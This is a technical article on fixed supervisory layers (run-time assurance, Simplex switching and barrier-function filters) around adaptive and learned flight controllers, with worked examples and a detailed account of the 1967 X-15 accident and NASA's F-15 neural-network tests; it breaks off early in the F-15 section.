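# Fixed supervisory controllers around adaptive and learning flight software in aircraft and spacecraft

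## How a fixed supervisory layer governs a learning controller

A flight controller is the software that turns measurements of an aircraft's or spacecraft's motion into commands for its control surfaces, engines or thrusters. Engineers normally set its rules and test them before flight. Some vehicles, most of them experimental, carry adaptive or learned controllers instead. An adaptive controller changes its own internal numbers while the vehicle operates. A learned controller, often a neural network, gets its numbers from data beforehand, and engineers usually freeze them before flight. Nobody can predict everything that either kind of controller will do.

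Engineers usually govern a learning controller by putting a simpler layer around it that does not learn. This layer, the supervisor, decides which controller commands the vehicle, using monitors that check the sensors, the vehicle's state and the commands themselves. When a monitor detects that a limit has been crossed, the supervisor hands control to a backup controller simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. This approach is called run-time assurance, and it does not require a learning component. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that the unverified controller can equally be a human pilot, and opens with the example of a fighter whose fixed layer pulled it out of a dive after its pilot had passed out. Much of the in-service experience with fixed layers comes from systems like this, which have no learning component.

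### Feedback, loops and gains

A feedback controller compares what the vehicle should be doing with what the sensors measure, and issues a command that shrinks the difference. Suppose an autopilot is set to hold the nose 5° above the horizon and the gyroscopes measure 3°. The controller moves the elevator in proportion to the 2° error, and the constant of proportionality is called the gain. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly, and if it is too high, the aircraft overshoots, corrects, overshoots the other way, and may swing harder each time. Engineers measure the distance from that kind of instability with the gain margin, which is how much the gain could increase before the swings stop dying out, and the phase margin, which is how much extra lag the loop could tolerate.

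Flight control loops are nested. An inner loop runs many times a second and holds the vehicle's attitude and rotation rates. An outer loop runs more slowly, compares the actual path with the intended one, and sets the inner loop's attitude targets. Route management and mission planning are two further levels above these loops. A bad inner loop can wreck a vehicle in seconds, while a badly chosen waypoint usually leaves time to react, so they need different monitors. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design for unmanned aircraft with a separate monitor and backup at each of the four levels.

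A single set of gains rarely suits a whole flight, because the same elevator deflection has a much larger effect at high speed than at low speed. The standard remedy is gain scheduling. Engineers design an ordinary controller, then work out and store good gains for a finite list of speeds, altitudes and aircraft configurations. In flight, the computer looks up the set that fits the current condition. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) describes this as a partial form of adaptation. At any one condition the controller is conventional, so engineers can verify each set separately. This takes work because, according to John Rushby's slides *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, some aircraft have as many as 30 schedules, with blending between them, and each schedule needs certifying.

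A schedule still contains only settings prepared in advance. It cannot cover an aircraft that has lost an unknown part of its tail, because there is no end to the ways an aircraft can be damaged. This is the main argument for controllers that adjust themselves.

### Adapting in flight, or frozen after training

One common adaptive design uses a reference model, a small simulation of how the vehicle should respond to a command. The software compares the vehicle's actual response with the model's and changes the controller's gains until the two agree. This creates two feedback processes, one that steers the vehicle and one that adjusts the controller's gains, and Rushby worries that they can interfere with each other.

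Slow adaptation may come too late to help a damaged aircraft, but Jacklin notes that fast adaptation often produces high-frequency oscillation, especially when the sensor signals are noisy. In calm flight, when the controller is already doing well, the errors it learns from become tiny, and the algorithm may start fitting its parameters to sensor noise. Engineers can stop the learning whenever the error is small, or they can inject a small test signal to keep the data informative, which sacrifices some smoothness.

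A frozen network has none of these problems in flight. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the example of a fuel gauge. Fuel tanks have awkward shapes and their sensors respond nonlinearly, so the conventional method stores a very large table that relates sensor signals to fuel quantity. Two companies, Goodrich and Barron Associates, trained a small network on data from a detailed model of the fuel system, checked it against separate data, and then fixed its weights. From then on the same inputs always gave the same reading. Testing did not establish how the network behaved between the tested points, so the engineers also needed a mathematical argument that its output could not jump there. Such an argument is feasible for a fuel gauge but harder for a network that flies an aircraft, because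 there are far more untested conditions between its test points.

### Why neither kind fits certification

Civil certification in the United States is based on the idea that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Software developers work from DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, guidelines from the aviation standards body RTCA. They write down what the software must do, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and run tests for which they already know the correct results.

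Adaptive controllers are hard to test. Their parameters are real numbers, which can take infinitely many values even within tight bounds, so no test campaign can cover them all. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the correct result of a test also depends on what the controller has learned so far, which the tester cannot observe. They call the difficulty of testing "insuperable unless guided by analysis".

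Jacklin reviewed DO-178B under 25 headings and judged six harder to satisfy for adaptive software than for ordinary software. These are the performance requirements, software requirements, verification plan, test cases, certification plan and life-cycle records. The last two are harder partly because the first four are. Some developers told him that ordinary assurance methods could satisfy every guideline. Jacklin replied that they could certainly write the documents, but that the standard contains no measure of whether the documents are good enough, and that without an earlier approval for comparison, neither the applicant nor the FAA can tell. As of 2008, the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system for national airspace. In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues still knew of none in a commercial aircraft.

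A frozen network fits the rules better, which in some ways makes the gap easier to miss. Engineers can show that the code reproduces the trained weights exactly, but it would pass the same checks if the network had learned the wrong function. Nor can engineers point to the weight that implements a given requirement, because the training data defines the intended behaviour and the network's structure bears little resemblance to the process it imitates.

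Wilkinson and colleagues recommend moving part of the burden from the software to the system around it. Designers should specify when adaptation may engage, what range each learned parameter may occupy, and what happens when a parameter leaves that range. Hobbs and colleagues argue that checking the outer layer gets no harder as the controller inside grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they change that controller.

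### The supervisor as a finite-state machine

A supervisor is usually a finite-state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a short list of states and changes state only when a listed condition is met. If it has four states and perhaps a dozen transitions, a reviewer can read them all. Details differ between vehicles, but a typical arrangement follows.

| State | What commands the vehicle | How the supervisor leaves the state |
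|---|---|---|
| Standby | A conventional controller or the pilot; the learning controller may compute, but its output goes nowhere | To engaged, when every entry condition holds and the crew or ground asks for it |
| Engaged | The learning controller | To backup, on any trip condition; to standby, if the crew disengages it |
| Backup | The backup controller | To standby or engaged, once the vehicle is well inside its limits and the cause has gone; to locked out, after repeated trips or a hardware fault |
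| Locked out | The backup controller or the pilot | Only by a human reset, often after landing |

Entry conditions are strict because waiting in standby does little harm. The sensors must agree, and the vehicle must be inside its envelope, the permitted range of speeds, altitudes, attitudes and loads. The learning controller's output must also be close to the command now in force, or the handover will jolt the vehicle. Many designs add a fader that moves from one command to the other over a second or so. Hobbs and colleagues also describe interlocks, which forbid a manoeuvre that would be harmless in free flight. For example, a spacecraft attached to another should not suddenly fire its thrusters, even if the command was calculated correctly. For adaptive controllers, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest letting the adaptation learn during standby, so that the vehicle does not have to be shaken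 to train the controller after engagement.

The learning controller loses its authority when a trip condition is met. Some trip conditions concern the vehicle, such as a predicted crossing of an altitude or speed limit. Others concern the controller, such as a learned parameter outside its range, an adaptation that fails to settle, or a computation that misses its deadline. A third group concerns the supervisor's own inputs, such as a frozen sensor value or a missing heartbeat, the regular signal a component sends to show that it is running.

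A single bad sensor sample should not trigger a takeover from a healthy controller, so designers add a persistence counter that trips only after several bad samples in a row. The counter reduces nuisance activations, which are warnings or takeovers when there is no real danger, but it also delays the reaction to real danger. At 50 samples a second, a count of three delays the trip by at most 60 milliseconds.

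The supervisor also needs a rule for returning control. If the backup takes over at a certain speed and gives control back as soon as the speed drops below it, an aggressive controller will push up to the limit again, and control will switch rapidly back and forth. Hysteresis prevents this by setting the threshold for return well inside the threshold for takeover. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds this into a programming framework for robots. In its drone trials, an off-the-shelf controller tuned for speed overshot its turns and ran into obstacles, and a controller derived from data mostly traced a figure of eight but sometimes strayed dangerously. Both flew acceptably for most of the mission, so it would have been wasteful to disable them permanently after the first takeover. The SOTER supervisor checks at a fixed interval, hands over to a safe controller when the drone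 could soon leave its permitted region, and returns control only from a smaller, "safer" region inside it. In other designs the backup latches, keeping control until a separate release condition is met, which may be a person's decision.

### Safe states, recoverable states and the switching rule

The table leaves open when exactly a predicted crossing should count as a trip. Two sets of states settle it.

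Let the safe set $S$ be all states (positions, speeds, attitudes and so on) that respect every limit. A vehicle in $S$ may still be unable to avoid leaving it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but cannot brake in time. Let the recoverable set $R$ be all states from which the backup controller, if it took over now, would keep the vehicle in $S$ for good. $R$ lies inside $S$ and depends on the backup, since a stronger brake makes more states recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues call $S$ the constraint set and use the word "safe" only for $R$, while *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the terms "admissible" and "recoverable" states.

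The supervisor checks the vehicle every $T$ seconds. The learning controller keeps authority only if every state the vehicle could reach before the next check lies in $S$ and every state it could be in at the next check lies in $R$. Otherwise, the backup commands the vehicle.

This preserves safety by induction over the checks. Write $x_k$ for the state at check $k$.

- Start: the supervisor engages the learning controller only from a recoverable state, so $x_0$ is in $R$.
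- Step, if the rule passes at $x_k$: whatever the learning controller commands, the vehicle stays in $S$ until the next check, and $x_{k+1}$ is in $R$.
- Step, if the rule fails at $x_k$: the backup takes over. Because $x_k$ is in $R$, the vehicle stays in $S$. The next state $x_{k+1}$ is also in $R$, because the backup's path from $x_{k+1}$ is simply the rest of its path from $x_k$.

So the vehicle is in $R$ at every check and in $S$ at every moment between checks. This holds however the learning controller chooses its commands, even if it chooses them at random.

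The guarantee covers only safety. If the primary controller were a random number generator, the supervisor would switch to the backup at once and stay there, keeping the vehicle safe but useless for its mission. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present run-time assurance as an addition to confidence in the primary controller and warn against using it as a substitute.

A looser version of the rule is possible if the supervisor receives the command that the learning controller proposes. The supervisor then checks only what happens if the vehicle follows that command for one interval and the backup afterwards, and need not account for the worst possible command. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) uses this check. The looser rule permits more, provided the command stays constant until the next check.

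### A spacecraft ten metres from a station

For example, a spacecraft might be 10 m from a space station and approaching it in a straight line, with a backup controller that can brake at 0.05 m/s². $S$ contains every state in which the spacecraft has not touched the station.

A vehicle moving at speed $v$ that brakes at rate $a$ stops after a distance $v^2/2a$. The state is recoverable when that distance is no more than the distance $d$ that remains:

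$$v^2 \le 2ad = 2 \times 0.05 \times 10 = 1, \qquad v \le 1.0 \text{ m/s}.$$

This is the edge of $R$ at 10 m, and a supervisor that watched continuously and reacted at once could use it as its limit. Now suppose that it checks only every 2 s, and that in between the learning controller might accelerate towards the station at 0.05 m/s². That is the worst it can do, because any gentler command leaves the craft both slower and further away. After 2 s the speed and distance are

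$$v' = v + 0.05 \times 2 = v + 0.1,$$

$$d' = 10 - 2v - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.05 \times 2^2 = 9.9 - 2v.$$

The rule demands that this new state be recoverable, so $v'^2 \le 2ad'$:

$$(v + 0.1)^2 \le 0.1\,(9.9 - 2v)$$

$$v^2 + 0.2v + 0.01 \le 0.99 - 0.2v$$

$$v^2 + 0.4v - 0.98 \le 0$$

$$v \le -0.2 + \sqrt{1.02} \approx 0.81 \text{ m/s}.$$

The craft is still moving forward at the end of the interval and has not reached the station, so it was in $S$ throughout. A craft that enters the interval at 0.81 m/s and accelerates throughout leaves it at 0.91 m/s with 8.28 m to go, which is the distance it needs to stop. Going 2 s without a check lowers its permitted speed by nearly a fifth. Under the looser rule, the supervisor would accept a proposal to coast for those 2 s at up to 0.90 m/s.

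### What the guarantee rests on

The same example shows how the proof fails when one of its assumptions does.

The supervisor depends on accurate sensors. If the range sensor reads 10 m when the station is 9 m away, a craft that the supervisor allows to approach at 0.81 m/s can strike the station at about 0.32 m/s even under full braking. Desai and colleagues explicitly assume that the components estimating the drone's position and speed stay within known error bounds. A designer can subtract a known bound from the distance before calculating the speed limit, but can't correct this way for an error with no known bound.

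The backup must work, and the model of the vehicle must be valid. If the thruster delivers 0.04 m/s² instead of the assumed 0.05 m/s², the same worst case ends in a collision at about 0.41 m/s. Engineers can allow for such errors by assuming the weakest braking they consider credible and by calculating a tube of possible paths instead of a single path. This shrinks $R$, so the supervisor intervenes earlier.

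Delay must have a known maximum. If the thrusters need another second to respond after a failed check, the horizon grows from 2 s to 3 s and the speed limit drops to 0.72 m/s. A persistence counter that waits for three failed checks in a row lowers the limit further, to 0.49 m/s, because up to 6 s can pass between the last good check and the takeover. Persistence counters therefore belong mainly on fast sensor checks, since using them on the boundary of $R$ greatly lowers the speed limit.

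The supervisor must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* stresses that the safety argument holds only if the backup and the switching logic execute in every control cycle. The basic design protects against faults in the complicated controller, but not against a crash of the computer that hosts all three components.

Finding $R$ is easy for a spacecraft moving along a line but hard for an aircraft. One approach is to calculate it before flight. If the backup has linear dynamics, engineers can find an ellipsoid of states that the backup never leaves, and the check in flight is then a single formula. For complicated vehicles, the known methods either become intractable or give a region much smaller than the true one. The alternative is to simulate the backup in flight, at every check, and see whether its path stays in $S$ and ends in a known safe state, such as a hover for a helicopter,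 a loiter circle for an aeroplane or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. This scales better, but a longer simulated path accumulates more error. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still identifies the description of the recoverable region as the constraint on safe switching.

With simulation in flight, the backup need not be verified in advance, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). The supervisor accepts a new command only together with a backup path that it has just checked, and it stores the last good path. If the backup later proposes something unsafe, the vehicle follows the stored path. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.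 Safety then depends on the checker and its model of the aircraft instead of on the backup, which is an improvement only where the model is good.

### Switching and filtering

This arrangement of an unverified controller, a verified backup and a switch between them is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The unmanned-aircraft standard ASTM F3269 builds on it, and Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still propose a Simplex layer for vehicles whose software includes large language and vision models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*.

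A switch is abrupt, though. One moment the learning controller has full authority, the next it has none. A filter works differently: it is always active and changes each command as little as safety allows. It needs a barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive inside the region to protect and zero on its edge. For a vehicle whose motion obeys $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, with $u$ the command, the filter solves this problem at each step:

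$$\min_{u \in U} \; \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command the learning controller outputs, and $U$ is the range of commands the actuators can deliver. The first term of the constraint is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$, so $h$ may fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it. As long as some command in $U$ always satisfies the constraint, the vehicle can approach the boundary but cannot cross it. To meet this condition, the designer must again know in advance a region in which the vehicle can always be kept.

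For the spacecraft, $h = 0.1d - v^2$ will serve. With $\alpha(h) = 0.2h$, and $u$ the acceleration towards the station, the constraint becomes

$$u \le -0.05 + \frac{0.2h}{2v}.$$

If the learning controller requests full acceleration, 0.05 m/s², at 10 m, the filter's response depends on speed. At 0.6 m/s it passes the command unchanged. At 0.8 m/s it brakes very lightly instead, at 0.005 m/s². Braking rises to 0.029 m/s² at 0.9 m/s and to the full 0.05 m/s² at 1.0 m/s. A Simplex switch would not intervene up to 0.81 m/s, and above that it would brake at the full rate. This comparison slightly favors the filter, because the filter's condition has to hold at every instant, and a filter that computed only every 2 s would need a margin of its own.

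*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of barrier functions on a modified F-16. The filter skips the optimisation, whose gradients require heavy computation for a full aircraft model, and instead blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre. The backup's share rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft nears a limit. Over five flights and fourteen test scenarios, a human pilot tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position, and the system kept the aircraft within all of them. No learned controller was flying, so the tests show how the filter behaves on a real aircraft but provide little evidence about the demands a network might place on it.

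Filtering gives smoother flight and leaves the learning controller more freedom. Switching is simpler for the crew, who can see which state the supervisor is in and may already know the backup manoeuvre from training. Hobbs and colleagues count that familiarity among the reasons pilots trust an automatic recovery.

### Crude controllers as a guardrail

Rushby's proposal addresses the cost of gain scheduling. An aircraft may need 30 certified schedules because each must fly it well. If the certified controllers only had to be safe, a few crude ones might cover the whole flight envelope and be cheaper to develop and certify. An adaptive controller could then work inside the region they protect, trimming the aircraft and improving its handling. A monitor would track a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that falls as long as the crude controller is bringing the aircraft back to its steady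 state. If the aircraft reached the limit set by this function, the crude controller would take over. The adaptive controller would not need full certification because safety would not depend on it.

Rushby finds this attractive for trim and for thinning out the schedules, but he does not think it helps with damaged aircraft, the case that advocates of adaptive control care about most. The guardrail and the crude controllers behind it assume an intact airframe. After serious damage, the backup may be unable to fly the aircraft, and the crew would want the guardrail removed. Someone or something must then decide whether the damage is bad enough to remove it. Rushby considers an automatic decision impossible to certify and expects that pilots would never use a manual switch. Wilkinson and colleagues, approaching the question from the FAA's side, similarly conclude that when adaptation reconfigures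 the flight controls after a failure, there may be no baseline to revert to. The safety case may then rest entirely on what engineers can prove about the adaptive controller itself.

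## The X-15 accident of 1967 and its adaptive controller

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams lost control of his X-15 rocket aircraft at about 230,000 ft. The aircraft spun, recovered, and then broke up as it descended, killing him. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the first and only loss of crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Later studies agree that this system, the Honeywell MH-96, was oscillating violently just before the break-up. They disagree about what caused the spin, and so about whether a better adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft.

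Between 1959 and 1968, NASA and the US Air Force made 199 flights with three X-15s. On each flight, a B-52 released the X-15 at about 45,000 ft, a rocket engine carried it up, sometimes out of the atmosphere, and the pilot glided to a landing about 12 minutes after release. Dynamic pressure, the push of the air on the aircraft, ranged from almost nothing to 1,889 pounds per square foot. The tail surfaces had no effect at the top of the arc, so small rocket jets called reaction controls turned the aircraft there. Two of the X-15s had fixed gains that the pilot could select, and the third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96 adaptive controller.

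### How the MH-96 set its gain

With the MH-96, the pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. The controller passed the command through a reference model, which in pitch was a simple lag with a time constant of half a second. It then moved the tail in proportion to the difference between the model's rate and the measured rate.

Call the gain $K$, and suppose that each degree of tail movement eventually produces $M$ degrees per second of rotation. Once things have settled, the aircraft's rate $q$ and the model's rate $q_m$ satisfy $q = KM(q_m - q)$, so

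$$q = \frac{KM}{1 + KM}\, q_m.$$

At $KM = 20$, the aircraft delivers 95% of the requested rate. If the tail then loses half its effectiveness, $KM$ falls to 10 and the aircraft still delivers 91%. A high gain therefore keeps the handling nearly the same when air conditions change.

If the gain keeps rising, though, the aircraft eventually starts to oscillate. Engineers normally stay well below this critical gain, but the MH-96's designers used it as a measurement. The controller raised its gain until a small limit cycle appeared, which is an oscillation that sustains itself at a steady size, and then held the gain near there. In 2008, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the system and wrote the signal that drives the gain as

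$$y = |G_f\,\delta_{ad}| - k_{set}.$$

Here $\delta_{ad}$ is the controller's output, $G_f$ is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which the oscillation should appear, and $k_{set}$ is the oscillation's largest acceptable size. The gain rises while $y$ is negative and falls when $y$ is positive. Since the oscillation begins at roughly the same $KM$ in thin and dense air, holding the gain at the point where it begins keeps $KM$ roughly constant. As the X-15 descended and $M$ grew, $K$ was supposed to fall to compensate, without any sensor measuring the air.

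NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers all 65 flights of the programme, which began in December 1961 and reached 354,200 ft. Through most of a flight, pilots rated the MH-96 about the same as the fixed-gain system. They preferred it outside the atmosphere and early in the descent, where its higher gain damped out oscillations before the air loads built up. It also compensated for changes to the aircraft, and the handling stayed the same when engineers coated one horizontal stabiliser with half an inch of experimental heat shield. The uniform response made landings feel odd, however, because the nose no longer sank as the aircraft slowed. Pilots were used to pulling steadily harder on the stick, so they began trimming the nose down beforehand to restore some of that pull.

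### How the gain went wrong

The same report found that most of the time the MH-96 did not operate near its critical gain. This usually made no difference, but the gain could be too high or too low.

The gain could be too low because the circuit that adjusted it, the gain changer, measured only the amount of signal in one band of frequencies. Electrical noise, turbulence and frequent pilot inputs all added signal in that band and could lower the gain. At high altitude, low gain could also leave the reaction controls off, because the MH-96 switched them on when its gain was high. On one flight, electrical noise degraded the automatic reaction controls so badly that the pilot switched to the manual ones.

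The gain could also be too high. The X-15's control linkages had a lot of play, and the limit cycle did not appear until a disturbance took up the slack. As a result, an aircraft descending from high altitude, where the gain was at its maximum, could reach denser air with the gain still at maximum. Even a small command could then saturate the actuators, driving them to a limit.

The hydraulic actuators could move the tail at most 26° per second. If the controller commands a swing of 15° each way once a second, the tail would have to move at up to 94° per second to follow. At 26° per second, it swings only 6.5° each way and reverses about 0.18 s after the command does. This smaller, delayed movement feeds the oscillation, which grows until the actuators are moving as fast as they can and then sustains itself as a second, much larger limit cycle.

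The gain changer should have detected the oscillation and cut the gain. NASA explains this failure using two earlier flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In both, large, slow signals drove the electronics to their limit. This masked the faster oscillation that the gain changer measured, so the gain went up instead of down. The X-15 pitched by moving the two halves of its horizontal tail together and rolled by moving them in opposite directions, so once the pitch axis had used up all the available movement, none was left for roll.

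### What supervised the MH-96

The MH-96 had no supervisor. Its protection consisted of duplicated hardware, bounds on the gain, and the pilot.

Each axis had two channels, and if one dropped out, the gain changer in the other raised its own gain to compensate. An interlock between the two kept a broken gain changer from pushing the gain past the critical level. If the model circuit or the variable-gain amplifier failed, monitors disengaged both channels. Fixed-gain channels ran constantly in parallel, so that some damping would remain without the jolt of a switchover, and they also set a minimum gain. These protections worked well against component failures. The electronics had ten in 65 flights, and the pilot noticed one of them.

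In the two roll incidents, however, the electronics worked as designed but used a misleading measurement. The upper limit on the gain did not help, because it stayed the same for the whole flight, and a gain that suited the edge of space was far too high at lower altitudes.

The remaining safeguard was the pilot, who could disengage the MH-96, select or drop its hold modes, and fire the jets by hand with a separate stick on his left. His main stick also kept its mechanical connection to the tail, which gave him control if the electronics failed but also let him command more than they could handle, saturating them at once. The automatic modes also sometimes worked against his commands. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) re-examines a 1962 flight on which Neil Armstrong tried to push the nose down against a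 mode that held the angle of attack.

### Flight 3-65

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the most detailed public timeline, based on the accident board's report. The B-52 released Adams's X-15 at 10:30:07. A minute later, at about 90,000 ft, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Managers had not required environmental testing of the experiment because it did not count as flight-critical.

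At 10:31:28 Adams reported malfunction lights for his flight-data computer and instruments. Six seconds later, with the lights still on, he switched his altitude, speed and flow-angle readings to the inertial equipment, which included that computer. He also switched his main attitude instrument to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. He then rocked the wings for an experiment and overshot the planned bank angles. The nose began to drift right. At 10:32:26 he reported that he had lost his pitch and roll dampers, the parts of the system that resist unwanted rotation.

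He reached a peak altitude of roughly 261,000 ft, according to the ground controller's call. *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (The Aviationist, 2017) gives 266,000 ft. At the peak, the nose pointed about 15° to the right of his flight path. The ground controller had just told him that he was "right on the heading" and kept telling him that he looked good.

At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the jets with the left stick. He was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he did so, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that he forgot. They also find that his inputs made sense for the instrument's normal mode but not for the precision mode it was in. He was probably reading the needles as if the instrument were in normal mode, and he did not correct the yaw. At 10:33:39 he said that the aircraft felt "squirrelly", and at 10:34:01 that he was in a spin. Two seconds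 later ground controllers asked him to retract his experiment and turn on a camera.

At 10:34:30, after three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin at about 118,000 ft and Mach 4.7, upside down in a 45° dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into its large limit cycle, driving the tail from stop to stop at 26° per second. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, under about 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

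### The dispute over the cause

Dydek and colleagues simulated the accident. They had no recorded flight data, so they took the order of events from the radio transcript and built a model of the X-15 and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 s into the flight. The simulated heading drifted, hovered around 15°, and then departed as the aircraft neared its peak altitude. The aircraft went into a spinning dive, and the adaptive gain began to cycle. They conclude that the failure changed the aircraft by more than the MH-96 could adapt to, and that the MH-96 lacked a proof of stability.

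They then replaced it with a controller that starts from a conventional gain schedule, designed at ten points along the planned trajectory, and adds an adaptive command. An adaptive controller can go badly wrong when an actuator is saturated (already at its stop), because the error persists whatever the controller does, and the gains keep changing in response. The new controller calculates the part of the error due to saturation, $e_\Delta$, and adapts only to the remainder, $e_u = e - e_\Delta$. It also keeps the adapted parameters within a bound. With the same 80% loss, this controller completed the simulated flight. They claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with a controller like theirs. They returned to the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), again with a controller designed to be stable under saturation.

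The claim about 200 flights goes well beyond the evidence. The authors imposed the 80% loss in the simulation, and they say only that the electrical disturbance could have caused it. The simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, whereas the real one recovered and then entered the fatal oscillation. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, shows the simulated limit cycle between 250 and 275 s, about when the 2008 paper warns that the model may stop being accurate. The simulation also has no pilot who could misread an instrument, because an automatic outer loop follows the planned path using accurate readings. The new controller handles a limit on how far a control surface can move, but the X-15's tail was also reaching its limit on how fast it could move. Two of the three authors were still extending the theory to cover both limits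 twelve years after Dydek's thesis, in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019).

NASA reviews in 2014 re-examined the flight. In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the MH-96 to trace the loss of control to electrical, instrument and flight control failures that also distorted the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues concluded that the arcing started the accident and that Adams had no reliable control while it lasted. They thought the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams's flying during the climb or the experiments, although the accident board had speculated that he was prone to vertigo.

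This account is better supported, but it still implicates the adaptive controller. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the MH-96's oscillation, and they list its known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. They also describe the reaction controls as intermittent during the disturbance, as one would expect if electrical noise was lowering the gain. If so, the gain changer failed twice, first by responding to noise and later by not responding to a real oscillation. Tail saturation made the dive fatal in either account of the last few seconds. NASA's 1971 report concludes that the saturated tail could not provide damping, so the motions left over from the spin overloaded the structure, while Barshi and colleagues attribute the loads to the tail's oscillation itself.

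The adaptive autopilot of NASA's Space Launch System rocket uses ideas from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

### What a supervisor would have had to detect

Several signs of trouble appeared well before the end of the flight. The times below come from Barshi and colleagues, and the responses are those a supervisor of the kind described earlier might have made.

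| Sign | Time before break-up | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in all the telemetry | 3 min 47 s | Cut power to the experiments |
| Computer and instrument malfunction lights | 3 min 26 s | Block the suspect computer as a source for the displays; cancel the experiments |
| Loss of the pitch and roll dampers | 2 min 28 s | Prepare for entry and nothing else |
| Tail cycling at its maximum rate | 17 s | Revert to fixed gain |

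The oscillation would have been the easiest to detect. No normal manoeuvre moves the tail repeatedly from stop to stop at full speed, and a monitor that read the tail's position directly would not have depended on the saturated electronics. It could have waited for several reversals before acting and still had most of the 17 seconds left. A supervisor could also have lowered the maximum gain as dynamic pressure rose. That would have required either air measurements, which the MH-96 was meant to make unnecessary, or an estimate from the inertial system, which was showing a malfunction light.

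The heading error was harder to detect. A 15° error is easy to recognise given a trustworthy heading, but once the flight-data computer malfunctioned, the aircraft had no backup source of reliable information at high altitude. Ground controllers also lacked reliable heading information. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that after the accident, the board recommended a heading indicator fed by telemetry, and NASA installed an attitude display in the control room.

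The fixed-gain channels were probably an adequate backup against the oscillation. NASA considered their gains high enough for an emergency anywhere in the envelope, and those gains were below the critical level in dense air. Barshi and colleagues think that disengaging the MH-96 entirely would probably also have prevented the oscillation, although NASA had thought a successful descent from high altitude unlikely without any augmentation. Even with the oscillation stopped, Adams would have been upside down in a steep dive at Mach 4.7, and it is much less certain that he could have pulled out without overloading the aircraft.

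Neither the fixed-gain channels nor the jets had an automatic spin recovery, and the tail had little air to work with at 230,000 ft. The aircraft came out of the spin through some combination of Adams's flying and its own stability, which the designers of a supervisor could not have counted on in advance. Under the switching rule, the supervisor should have taken over before the spin began, while the nose was still drifting and the only instruments that could have shown the drift were in doubt.

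## NASA's F-15 with a learning neural network

In 2006 NASA flew a neural network that kept learning during the flight, while fixed software in separate computers limited its commands and could disengage it. The X-15's adaptive controller had no such supervisor to disconnect it when its adaptation went wrong. NASA's project, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, aimed to help pilots control an aircraft after a failure or damage. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues write in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that crews have landed some severely damaged aircraft, usually because the pilots were very skilled and very lucky. They hoped that adaptive control would reduce the need for such skill and luck.

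The project had two generations. According to Burken, one of its engineers, the first had to estimate the aircraft's aerodynamic characteristics in flight. The second, used in the flights described here, adjusted its commands directly from measured errors, without first identifying what had changed.

### Four channels and a single one

The aircraft, the NF-15B, was a heavily modified early F-15 with small extra surfaces called canards ahead of its wings. It had no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces, so it could not fly without its computers. The computers had four redundant channels. In each, two processors ran the conventional control laws and managed the redundancy, and a third ran a research controller. The neural network ran in a separate, single-channel computer. Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS* lists the control laws as Class A software and the network as Class B, with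 code generated directly from the engineers' block diagrams.

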